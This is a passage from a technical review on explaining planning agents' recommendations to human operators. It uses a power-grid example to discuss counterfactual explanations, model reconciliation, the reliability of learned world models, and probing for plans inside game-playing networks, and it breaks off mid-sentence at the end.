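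Singh and colleagues do this with a reverse world model, which they added to the third version of Dreamer. The reverse model takes an action and the state after it and generates a state that could have come before. The explanation is produced as follows:

1. The agent takes an action in the current state, and the user names the action she expected.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that the expected action would lead to.
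3. The reverse model works back from that state and the expected action to an earlier state.
4. The program turns the earlier state into a picture and shows it beside what the agent actually saw.

The reverse model trains alongside the ordinary one on the same recorded experience, with the order of events reversed and the rewards removed. It learns from situations in which the agent took each action, so the situations it generates should resemble those in which the agent normally takes that action. For the power line, it might generate a grid whose northern line was already nearly full. The operator would learn that the agent's choice depended on spare capacity there, and could check whether the line had any.

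This procedure does not confirm that the agent would choose the expected action in the generated state. Giving that state to the policy would be an easy way to check.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people, 33 of them in a control group. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in a game world with invented recipes. The other 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Someone had tampered with one object in each scenario, and participants had to say which object and what had happened to it. They chose from four objects and four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

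| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A necessary object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large difference, and the explanations didn't noticeably change how long people took. The first scenario was hard for both groups, presumably because people didn't suspect an object the recipe didn't need. The control group did worse there than random guessing.

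However, the experiment's design favoured the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents by training each one in a single fixed layout, so that it would fail when anything changed. Each agent had seen only its original layout, so the generated pictures would mostly show the scene before it was altered, and participants could look for the difference. An agent trained on many different grids would have no single "normal" scene to show. The control group received no other explanation, so it's unclear whether the reverse model did any better than an ordinary screenshot from training.

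The explanations also increased people's stated trust, although the agent had failed in every scenario they watched. Understanding better why an agent fails could justify more trust in situations where nothing has changed. It could also just make people feel better about an unreliable system, and the survey can't show which happened.

### Finding a situation the agent could reach

Singh's pictures show what the world should have looked like earlier, while Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, look for a situation that could still happen. They argue that two states can look nearly identical but be many steps apart, and that chance events may change what the agent would do by the time someone has brought about the suggested situation.

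Their program, RACCER, starts at the current state and searches through sequences of actions for a state in which the agent would take the action the user asked about. It scores each sequence by adding three penalties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- the number of actions needed
- one minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself
- the share of simulations in which the agent, after those actions, still doesn't do what the user asked about

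Suppose that in one sequence the agent makes two other switches and then cuts the generator. If the maximum is 20 actions, the first penalty is 2/20 = 0.1. If the agent would make those switches with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the second penalty is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it cuts the generator in 8 of 10 simulations, the third penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the total is 1.0. A different sequence needs only one action, but the agent has a 10% chance of taking it and then cuts the generator in half of the simulations. Its total is 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.45. RACCER would show the operator the longer sequence because its total is lower.

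Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative network to alter the current state directly. They tested both in two small grid worlds, one of which involved shooting a dragon from behind trees and walls. For fully trained agents, GANterfactual-RL always produced a state, but the agent would have taken the requested action in only 58% of those states in one world and 46% in the other. The agent would have taken the requested action in every state RACCER found, but RACCER found a state for only 75.4% and 80.75% of the questions, respectively.

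Most of the program's failures were reasonable. In the dragon world, 80 of the 123 unanswered questions were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take, such as going left when the dragon is always to the right. "No nearby situation would make the agent do this" might itself be a useful answer, but the operator would need to know how thoroughly the program had searched.

A user study with 121 people gave mixed results. Those who had seen RACCER's examples predicted the agent's actions with 76.19% accuracy, compared with 70.94% for the rival method. But when they had to choose which of two agents better suited a stated goal, such as finishing quickly regardless of anything else, they were right 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% for the other group. That difference could easily be chance, and neither group did much better than guessing. The study had no group without explanations,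 so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

If the agent is wrong, this kind of answer can expose a bad reason. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot whose behaviour depends on the colour of a pallet. If a grid agent would cut the generator only when an unrelated meter reads zero, the operator has good reason to ignore its advice.

But both papers also present their explanations as guidance for getting the agent to do what the user wants. This makes sense for someone who can repaint a pallet but can't retrain a robot, though Singh and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the explanations this way. An operator who correctly wants to cut the generator needs a way to overrule the agent, and shouldn't have to rearrange the grid until it chooses the same action.

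### Correcting the operator's picture of the grid

The comparisons so far mostly help an operator who can't work out the consequences of each action. But an operator may also be reasoning correctly from different facts from the agent's. Chakraborti and colleagues treat these as separate problems in their survey of explainable planning, because more detail about a plan won't persuade someone who thinks one of its steps is impossible.

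Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define the second problem precisely. A model M consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The agent has a model Mᴬ, and it has an estimate Mᴴ of what the person believes. Its plan π is the cheapest in Mᴬ but not in Mᴴ. An explanation E is a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which brings it closer to Mᴬ. The explanation is complete if π is a cheapest plan in the changed model:

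cost of π in (Mᴴ + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (Mᴴ + E)

Their program searches for the smallest E for which this holds. It starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time, and plans again after each change until the agent's plan is the best one.

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it will fall over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. Her model of the robot is missing these three facts, but she needs only one of them, that the robot can't drive unless its arm is tucked. Once she knows it, the robot's plan is optimal in her model too.

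The original definition has no probabilities, but the same idea works with expected costs. Suppose the operator and the agent disagree about three things:

| | Operator's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Northern line | under repair, so a 20% chance of a second overload after switching | in service, so a 5% chance |
| Cost of cutting the generator | 30 | 40 |
| Cost of an emergency | 150 | 200 |
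| Expected cost of switching | 62 | 17 |
| Expected cost of cutting the generator | 30 | 40 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 45 | 60 |

If the agent corrects only her belief about the northern line, switching drops to 17 in her model and becomes the best option. If it corrects one or both of the costs but not the line, she will still prefer to cut the generator. The smallest complete explanation is therefore "The northern line is back in service."

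A short explanation can become invalid when the person later learns about another difference between the models. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter version that stays valid whatever else she learns, but it may have to include more facts.

### Explaining a plan or choosing an expected one

The agent could also avoid the explanation by doing what the operator expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner weigh the two. It chooses a plan and an explanation together to minimise

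number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan

where α is a number that the designer sets. In the power line example, switching requires one explained fact and has no extra cost, for a total of 1. Cutting the generator requires no explanation but costs 23 more in the agent's model, for a total of 23α. The agent switches and explains if α is above 1/23, or about 0.043. Below that, it cuts the generator.

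The researchers illustrated the trade-off with a search-and-rescue robot whose supervisor had an outdated map. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 map corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that already made sense on the supervisor's map needed no corrections but cost 16.

This trade makes sense when communication is difficult, as it is for a robot in a collapsed building. A low α seems hard to justify in a control room, where adding a sentence takes little effort. The agent would spend an extra 23 to agree with the operator, and she would never find out that the northern line was back. If she rejected its recommendation instead, they would at least know that they disagreed about something.

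### Do people accept corrections to their model?

In a 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested these explanations in the rescue setting. First they asked 22 people to play the robot and justify a route by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Those with no limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly produced the kind of minimal set the algorithm looks for. Participants were more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of alternatives.

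In the second part, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable. They could give up a few points to get an explanation, and most of those who did judged the route correctly. People asked for explanations about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map, so people don't always recognize that a route is optimal given their own beliefs. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route.

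The players had been warned of a heavy penalty for accepting a route that couldn't be carried out, but the study contained no such routes, and the robot's map was always right. The study therefore shows that people can use true corrections to recognise a good plan, but it didn't test whether they would notice a false correction, which matters more to an operator who has to catch the agent's mistakes.

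Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) found in *VizXP* that people on average understood these explanations better as diagrams than as text. According to research described in the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, people can also value two explanations of the same length quite differently, so the smallest set of changes may not be the most helpful one.

### When the agent's model is a neural network

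Model reconciliation compares two lists of facts, but a learned world model such as MuZero's has no such list. The method also requires knowing what the operator believes. Later versions relax this requirement, and some produce a single explanation that works for several possible user models, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026). These versions still require the agent's own model in a readable form.

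*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) builds a partial symbolic model of the agent's world in terms that the user specifies. The model describes what an action requires in those terms, and the program uses it to answer questions about alternatives the user suggests.

On a grid, the operator might supply the terms "northern line in service", "evening peak" and "wind above forecast", with examples of each for training a classifier. A program could then try the switch in many simulated states and look for a term that applies whenever the switch succeeds. If the northern line is in service in all the successful cases and out of service in most of the failures, the program can report that the switch depends on that line, even if the network does not represent it separately.

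The quality of this kind of explanation depends on the terms available to it. If the switch depends on a transformer's temperature and nobody supplied a term for that, the program may find no rule, or accept one that happened to fit the cases it tried. The rule also describes how the simulated grid behaves, which may not be why the agent chose the action. Sreedharan's team lists collecting the terms, handling chance events and choosing a confidence threshold among the topics that need further discussion.

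### When the operator's facts are the right ones

Model reconciliation has the most trouble when the operator is right and the agent is wrong, because it normally assumes that the agent's model is correct. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists this first among the usual assumptions. The program therefore considers only changes that move the operator's beliefs towards the agent's.

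Suppose a repair crew really is working on the northern line, but nobody has updated the agent's data. The agent will give the same explanation as before, that the line is in service. This explanation is faithful to the agent's reasoning but false. An operator who trusts the system more than her own memory could approve a switch with a 20% chance of a second overload.

She can at least check a specific claim like "the northern line is in service" with a phone call, which she can't do with "switching has a value of −17". In Chakraborti's 2017 paper, a person can respond to an explanation by asking the agent to change its model. Sreedharan and colleagues report that their symbolic terms let users advise the agent and sometimes fix an incorrect model.

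In the power line example, one correction would be enough to change the agent's recommendation. If the northern line were marked as under repair, the agent's expected costs would become 62 for switching, 40 for cutting the generator and 60 for waiting, so it would recommend cutting the generator, as the operator originally wanted. This requires an agent that takes the line's status as an input and has learned how a closed line affects the others. Otherwise, the correction won't improve its prediction, and the operator will have to overrule the agent.

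## How far can an operator trust the futures the agent simulates?

The agent recommends switching the substation because it predicts a 5% chance of a second overload, but the true chance may be higher. Learned world models tend to predict well a few steps ahead in familiar situations, but much less well over long rollouts or for actions the agent rarely takes. The confidence measures that researchers have tested often fail to distinguish the reliable predictions from the unreliable ones.

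### Predicting the cost without predicting the grid

MuZero's hidden states don't have to record the load on any line. If a second overload costs 300 whether it hits the eastern or the western line, the model can give the correct expected cost of 17 without distinguishing the two futures. Researchers call a model value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each policy the correct value, whatever its hidden states contain.

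Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's search in Gomoku sometimes continued past the end of the game, into positions that can't occur. The decoded boards became blurry there, but the predicted values still matched the result of the game for about ten more steps.

An agent can predict reward accurately and still predict other things badly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, on making a simulated cheetah run. All five predicted reward with little error. But the sizes that were worse at predicting how actions would change the task's other measurable variables also ran worse, and the largest performed terribly, though its reward predictions were among the best. These results are a reason for caution, but five related models and one task aren't enough to establish a general rule.

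Training on observations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vakalis also tested LeWorldModel, which learns from video without reward. Its hidden state contained the cheetah's current speed, but it predicted how different actions would change that speed five steps later less accurately than assuming the actions made no difference. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, were about as accurate as that assumption.

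### How small errors grow over a rollout

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. Suppose the load on the northern line grows 1% more than the model predicts at every five-minute step. After an hour, or 12 steps, the real load is 1.01¹² = 1.127 times the prediction. If the agent expects the line to be at 90% of its limit, it is actually at 101%.

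Guei's team studied this in MuZero with 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). Adding a decoder to turn the hidden states into pictures didn't noticeably harm play overall. MuZero trained on five-step rollouts, and the team then decoded rollouts of up to 20 steps.

The stones on the boards stayed fairly clear for the first few steps but had blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even in the current state, before any simulation. The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position in a form the decoder missed, but no one could tell that from the picture.

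MuZero played well anyway, partly because its search averages the values of many simulated states. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a typical single value. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction. A larger search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once it reached thousands of simulations.

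The same limit would apply to the power line. If the model puts the chance of a second overload at 5% when it is really 20%, more simulations will only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Good performance is also a weak reason to trust the details of a simulated future. The agent only has to rank the options correctly to choose well, but an operator who asks what happens next needs a correct prediction of which line will overload and when.

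### Why "what if" questions are risky

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model on actions that MuZero would not normally choose. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lunar Lander, and another 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the real rewards, r, with the rewards the model predicted, u:

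error = |(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁)|

Even when the agent followed its own policy, the prediction error was near zero only over short horizons and grew with their length. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

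MuZero's search normally avoids much of this problem because the network's prior directs it towards familiar actions, whose results the model predicts better. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the game's true rules.

An operator's "what if" question removes the same protection. If the agent almost never waits when a line is about to overload, its model has little recent data on what waiting leads to. The predicted cost of 60 could be far too high or too low, even if the 17 for switching is accurate. Resuming the search from the neglected branch, as Baier and Kaisers let players do, would reduce the sampling noise but wouldn't correct the model.

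Errors in the model could also make an expert's good idea look bad. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when they evaluated the better policies that the same agent learned later. An agent seldom takes an action that its model underrates, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake. Both games were small and had no randomness, and He and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to agents trained in other ways. Still, an interface could easily show the operator how often the agent had taken each action in similar states, and a low count would give her reason to doubt the comparison.

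### How many rollouts are enough?

Even a perfectly accurate model can mislead an operator who sees only a few of its rollouts. If each rollout has a probability p of ending in a second overload, the chance that n independent rollouts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% risk and five rollouts, this chance is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Whether this matters depends on how the true risk compares with 12.7%, the break-even point between switching and cutting the generator.

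| Risk of a second overload | Expected cost of switching | Cheapest option on average | No overload in 5 rollouts | No overload in 20 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | Switch | 77% | 36% |
| 12.7% | 40 | Tie | 51% | 7% |
| 20% | 62 | Cut the generator | 33% | 1% |

The agent's recommendation is therefore wrong only if the true risk is more than about 2.5 times its 5% estimate. Five rollouts without an overload are almost no evidence that the risk is below the break-even point of 12.7%, since a risk that high would produce them about half the time. The operator would need 23 such rollouts in a row to rule out that risk with 95% confidence, and 59 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overload if the risk is 5%.

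These calculations assume that the model generates failures as often as they really happen. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested this for six video world models using scenes with known odds, such as rolling a die or dropping a ball through rows of pegs. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene from the same starting image. The outcomes differed significantly from the correct odds in 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene that had enough usable videos to test. In all 32 of the die videos from Google's Veo 3.1, the die landed on the same number.

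With only 32 videos, the test could reliably detect only large errors, so the other 16 combinations may not be accurate either. The models generally produced a few outcomes far too often. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that such rollouts hide rare dangers, which matters if engineers use them to test safety-critical systems. These models are general video generators, not models of a power grid, but a grid model with the same fault might almost never simulate the second overload. A thousand rollouts without that overload would then be falsely reassuring.

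### KataGo was sure it was winning

An agent can also simulate the future perfectly and still misjudge it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. It uses the exact rules of Go, rather than a learned model, to work out where the stones will be, but it relies on a neural network to judge who is winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it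 lost the ring.

More search helped only partly. With ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. The defences against known attacks worked well, but new attackers beat every version. The figures below use 65,536 simulations per move. The first comes from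 *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences faced different attackers, so the table can't be used to rank them. All of these attacks were variations on capturing a ring, and people find the variations easy to handle. Similarly, retraining a grid agent on an accident would probably prevent an exact repeat, but a slightly different accident could still cause it to fail.

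Weather doesn't search for an agent's weaknesses the way a trained opponent does, so these results can't show how often a grid agent would fail. But they show that an agent can be extremely confident in a situation it has badly misunderstood. If the agent reports a 99% chance that the grid will hold, the operator can't assume it would have reported a lower number if conditions were unfamiliar.

### Good video and good planning

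An operator can watch a video of what Dreamer 4 and similar models predict, which may be more persuasive than a number. However, *World-in-World* (2025) tested video world models by using them to plan and found that visual quality alone didn't guarantee success. Whether the video followed the requested action mattered more. Further training on records of actions and their results also helped more than starting from a better video generator.

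Other benchmarks give similar results. In *WorldArena* (2026), the models with the best-looking video tended to drift away from the meaning of the scene. In *Wow, wo, val!* (2026), the video model Kling scored highest for obeying physical laws but only 37.93 out of 100 overall, because it was poor at following instructions and planning. An operator who asks how cutting the generator would affect the evening peak can't use a video that shows the effect of some other action, however plausible it looks.

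Planning improves when the planner can see each result before choosing the next step. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates a multi-step task one clip at a time. It completed 33.33% of tasks when its planner could see the clips so far, compared with 14.72% when the planner had only the goal and a list of past actions. This shows that the planner can react to errors it sees, but it doesn't show that the clips match reality, because the model generates them.

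### What to show the operator

Replacing a single expected cost with a range can hide the one outcome that matters. For switching, a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would run from 2 to 2, leaving out the 5% chance of a cost of 302. It would be better to state the bad outcome separately, with its probability and cost.

The probability needs its own range. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes randomness in the world from a model's lack of knowledge. The 5% describes randomness, and a range around it would show how uncertain the agent is about the true figure. If the range is 3% to 8%, switching is the best option throughout. A range of 2% to 25% includes the break-even point of 12.7%, so the operator should know that the recommendation could be wrong.

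One common way to estimate such a range is to train several world models on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree. This works reasonably well near the training data. In Vakalis's tests, the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions typical of a trained policy, but only 0.027 for random actions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement is therefore least informative for unusual actions, which are often the ones an operator asks about.

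Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement would reveal a change in the world itself. They trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. One step ahead in familiar conditions, disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Over a longer imagined rollout, which is what a planner uses, it was little better than chance. Then the researchers changed the physics partway through and compared each measure with its normal level:

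| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Gap between prediction and observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the models made much larger errors but agreed with each other more. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the models ignoring how the block had responded to earlier pushes. All three models did this, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. The study used only three models, with much less training than the original, but it found the same flaw in the original. Several grid models trained on the same records could likewise all agree on 5% because none of them had learned to recognise a failing transformer.

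Another option is a direct warning that the model is outside its training range. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to mark in red the parts of each frame that it had probably got wrong. In one example, the red area covered a carrot that appeared from nowhere in a robot's grip. The model also flagged errors in tests with unfamiliar objects and lighting, although the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training. Overall, confidence and error were weakly to moderately correlated (−0.373 and −0.172 for two versions of the method). An operator could use such a map to find suspicious areas, but an unmarked area might still be wrong.

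Mei's team tested changes that a camera can see, but a change in friction or a generator that has become slower to respond may look normal until someone acts. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) presents a detector for changes in how actions take effect, with a guarantee on its false alarm rate. A warning such as "the generator is responding more slowly than in training" would be more useful to an operator than a general confidence score, because she can check the warning.

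The agent's record of past predictions may be the easiest evidence for an operator to interpret. Suppose it has made 40 similar switches and predicted a 5% risk of a second overload each time. If the predictions were right, about two of the switches should have led to one, compared with about five if the true risk were 12.7%. Seeing only two wouldn't be conclusive, because a 12.7% risk would produce two or fewer about 10% of the time. The record is also weak evidence of how well the agent predicts under changed conditions or for options it never took.

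In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the gap between prediction and observation responded to all three changes in the table, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted. On the grid, the agent could predict the load on each line five minutes after the switch, and the operator could compare the predictions with the meters. If the gap is much larger than usual, she has a reason to distrust the forecast for the evening peak and may still have time to cut the generator.

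## What can be explained when the planning happens inside a neural network?

Some networks look ahead within their layers, so they leave no search tree to inspect. Researchers have decoded plans from several game-playing networks and changed the agents' behaviour by editing those plans. Operators can't do this themselves, and an agent may not follow even a correctly decoded plan. Language-model agents write out their reasoning, but the text can leave out what determined the answer.

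### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a particular concept from them. For the power line, researchers could record a grid agent's activations in thousands of situations, note whether it switched a certain substation within the next hour, and train a probe to predict this. The usual kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each possible answer k and picks the highest:

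score(k) = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns.

If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the future switch, but the agent may not be using it. For instance, its network surely represents the load on the line, and a high load predicts switching whether or not the agent plans ahead. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw input alone, or on the activations of a network with random weights.

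An intervention changes the network's activations to test whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. The simplest kind adds the probe's direction wₖ to the activations g. If pushing the activations towards "will switch substation B" makes the agent switch substation B, and equally large random pushes don't, the agent's choice depends on what the probe found. This is stronger evidence than the probe's correlation because it tests for a cause. However, a push that is too strong can make an agent act at random.

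### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The best-studied agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations from one move to the next. It learned from reward alone, without a world model or a search procedure, but it solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before moving. This suggests that it plans, although learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

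In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe took 32 activations for that square as input and output one of four directions or "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

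When the answers were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They shifted the activations on the short route towards "never" and those at the start of the long route towards the direction that route required. In the network's third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random shifts of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of attempts for walking and 4.1% for boxes. Edits to the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding in 56.2% of attempts.

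*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on difficult standard levels. The probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps ahead. The table compares how well four probes predicted the agent's behaviour with how often editing the activations changed it. The prediction score, F1, penalises both missed and false predictions. The best case counts an edit as successful if it worked for any of the available alternatives.

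| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third probes predicted the agent's behaviour fairly well, but editing what they had found rarely had any effect. An operator who saw those predictions on a screen could therefore anticipate the agent's behaviour reasonably well but would learn little about what caused it.

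The same study explained why the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. Circling gives it more time to compute. Its decoded plan was worse than usual when it began to circle, and then improved faster than usual. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Someone who saw only the agent's movements could easily have reported a malfunction.

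A later study did without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's channels, each of which holds one activation per square. In 59 of the 96 channels, the activations directly recorded future movements. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

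1. It marks squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its learned weights extend these marks into routes, a square at a time, from both ends.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Clearing the stored values in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing those in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits made with the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks of this type.

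Their work also shows how a sensible explanation can be unfaithful. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with each step, so the obvious reason for it to take the shorter of two routes is to lose less reward. But the path channels don't record the length of a route. The shorter route usually wins because it connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take a longer one. A grid agent could likewise choose the cheapest action without representing its cost anywhere. The explanation "switching costs 17 and cutting the generator costs 40" would then be true, but it wouldn't be why the agent chose to switch.

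Plans are unusually easy to find in a network that plays Sokoban, because the game has no randomness and the network's activations line up with the squares of the board. A power grid has neither advantage. Bush's team also found some evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### A chess network that ignores its own solution

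In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They removed its tree search and used only the network that proposes moves, which chooses a move in a single pass. They then selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

The main test replaced the network's activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Disrupting it in one layer reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%, while disrupting the most important unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

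This was good evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play in puzzles chosen to require it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weak traces of the player's fourth move. How far ahead the network looked depended heavily on the type of position. Disrupting one winning line often made the network choose another, which suggests that it considers more than one.

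The most important limit for an operator is that a network's final output can be wrong even when an intermediate layer had the correct move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows this in thousands of puzzles by working out which move Leela's network would output if it stopped after each layer. In some of them, the correct move was an immediate checkmate.

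In 8,648 puzzles that the network got wrong, its look-ahead still worked. The network represented the winning line, and disrupting that representation made the correct move less likely. But the late layers favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

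So a decoded plan can be real and correct even when the agent does something else. On the grid, a display might show a plan to switch the substation while the agent recommends cutting the generator. That conflict could be a useful warning, but the alarm would need careful design. The network's middle layers rank moves almost independently of its final ranking, so an alarm that simply compared the two rankings would go off constantly.

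Comparing an agent's value estimates with its chosen action may be a simpler check, since it doesn't require a probe. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues don't report how often the two disagree when the chosen move is right, so the number of false alarms is unknown. They found that Leela recovers the solutions with its tree search restored and enough time.

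### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. Failing to find a concept is harder to interpret. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on a four-in-a-row game and found that it represented three in a row, but they couldn't find a representation of two in a row. The network may not have learned that concept, or it may have stored it in a form their probe couldn't read.

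Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same tree. It looks for a list of weights v that separates them at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

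Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it keeps most of them at zero. The result v represents something that the preferred line has more of throughout. (For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.)

Most of the candidates were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

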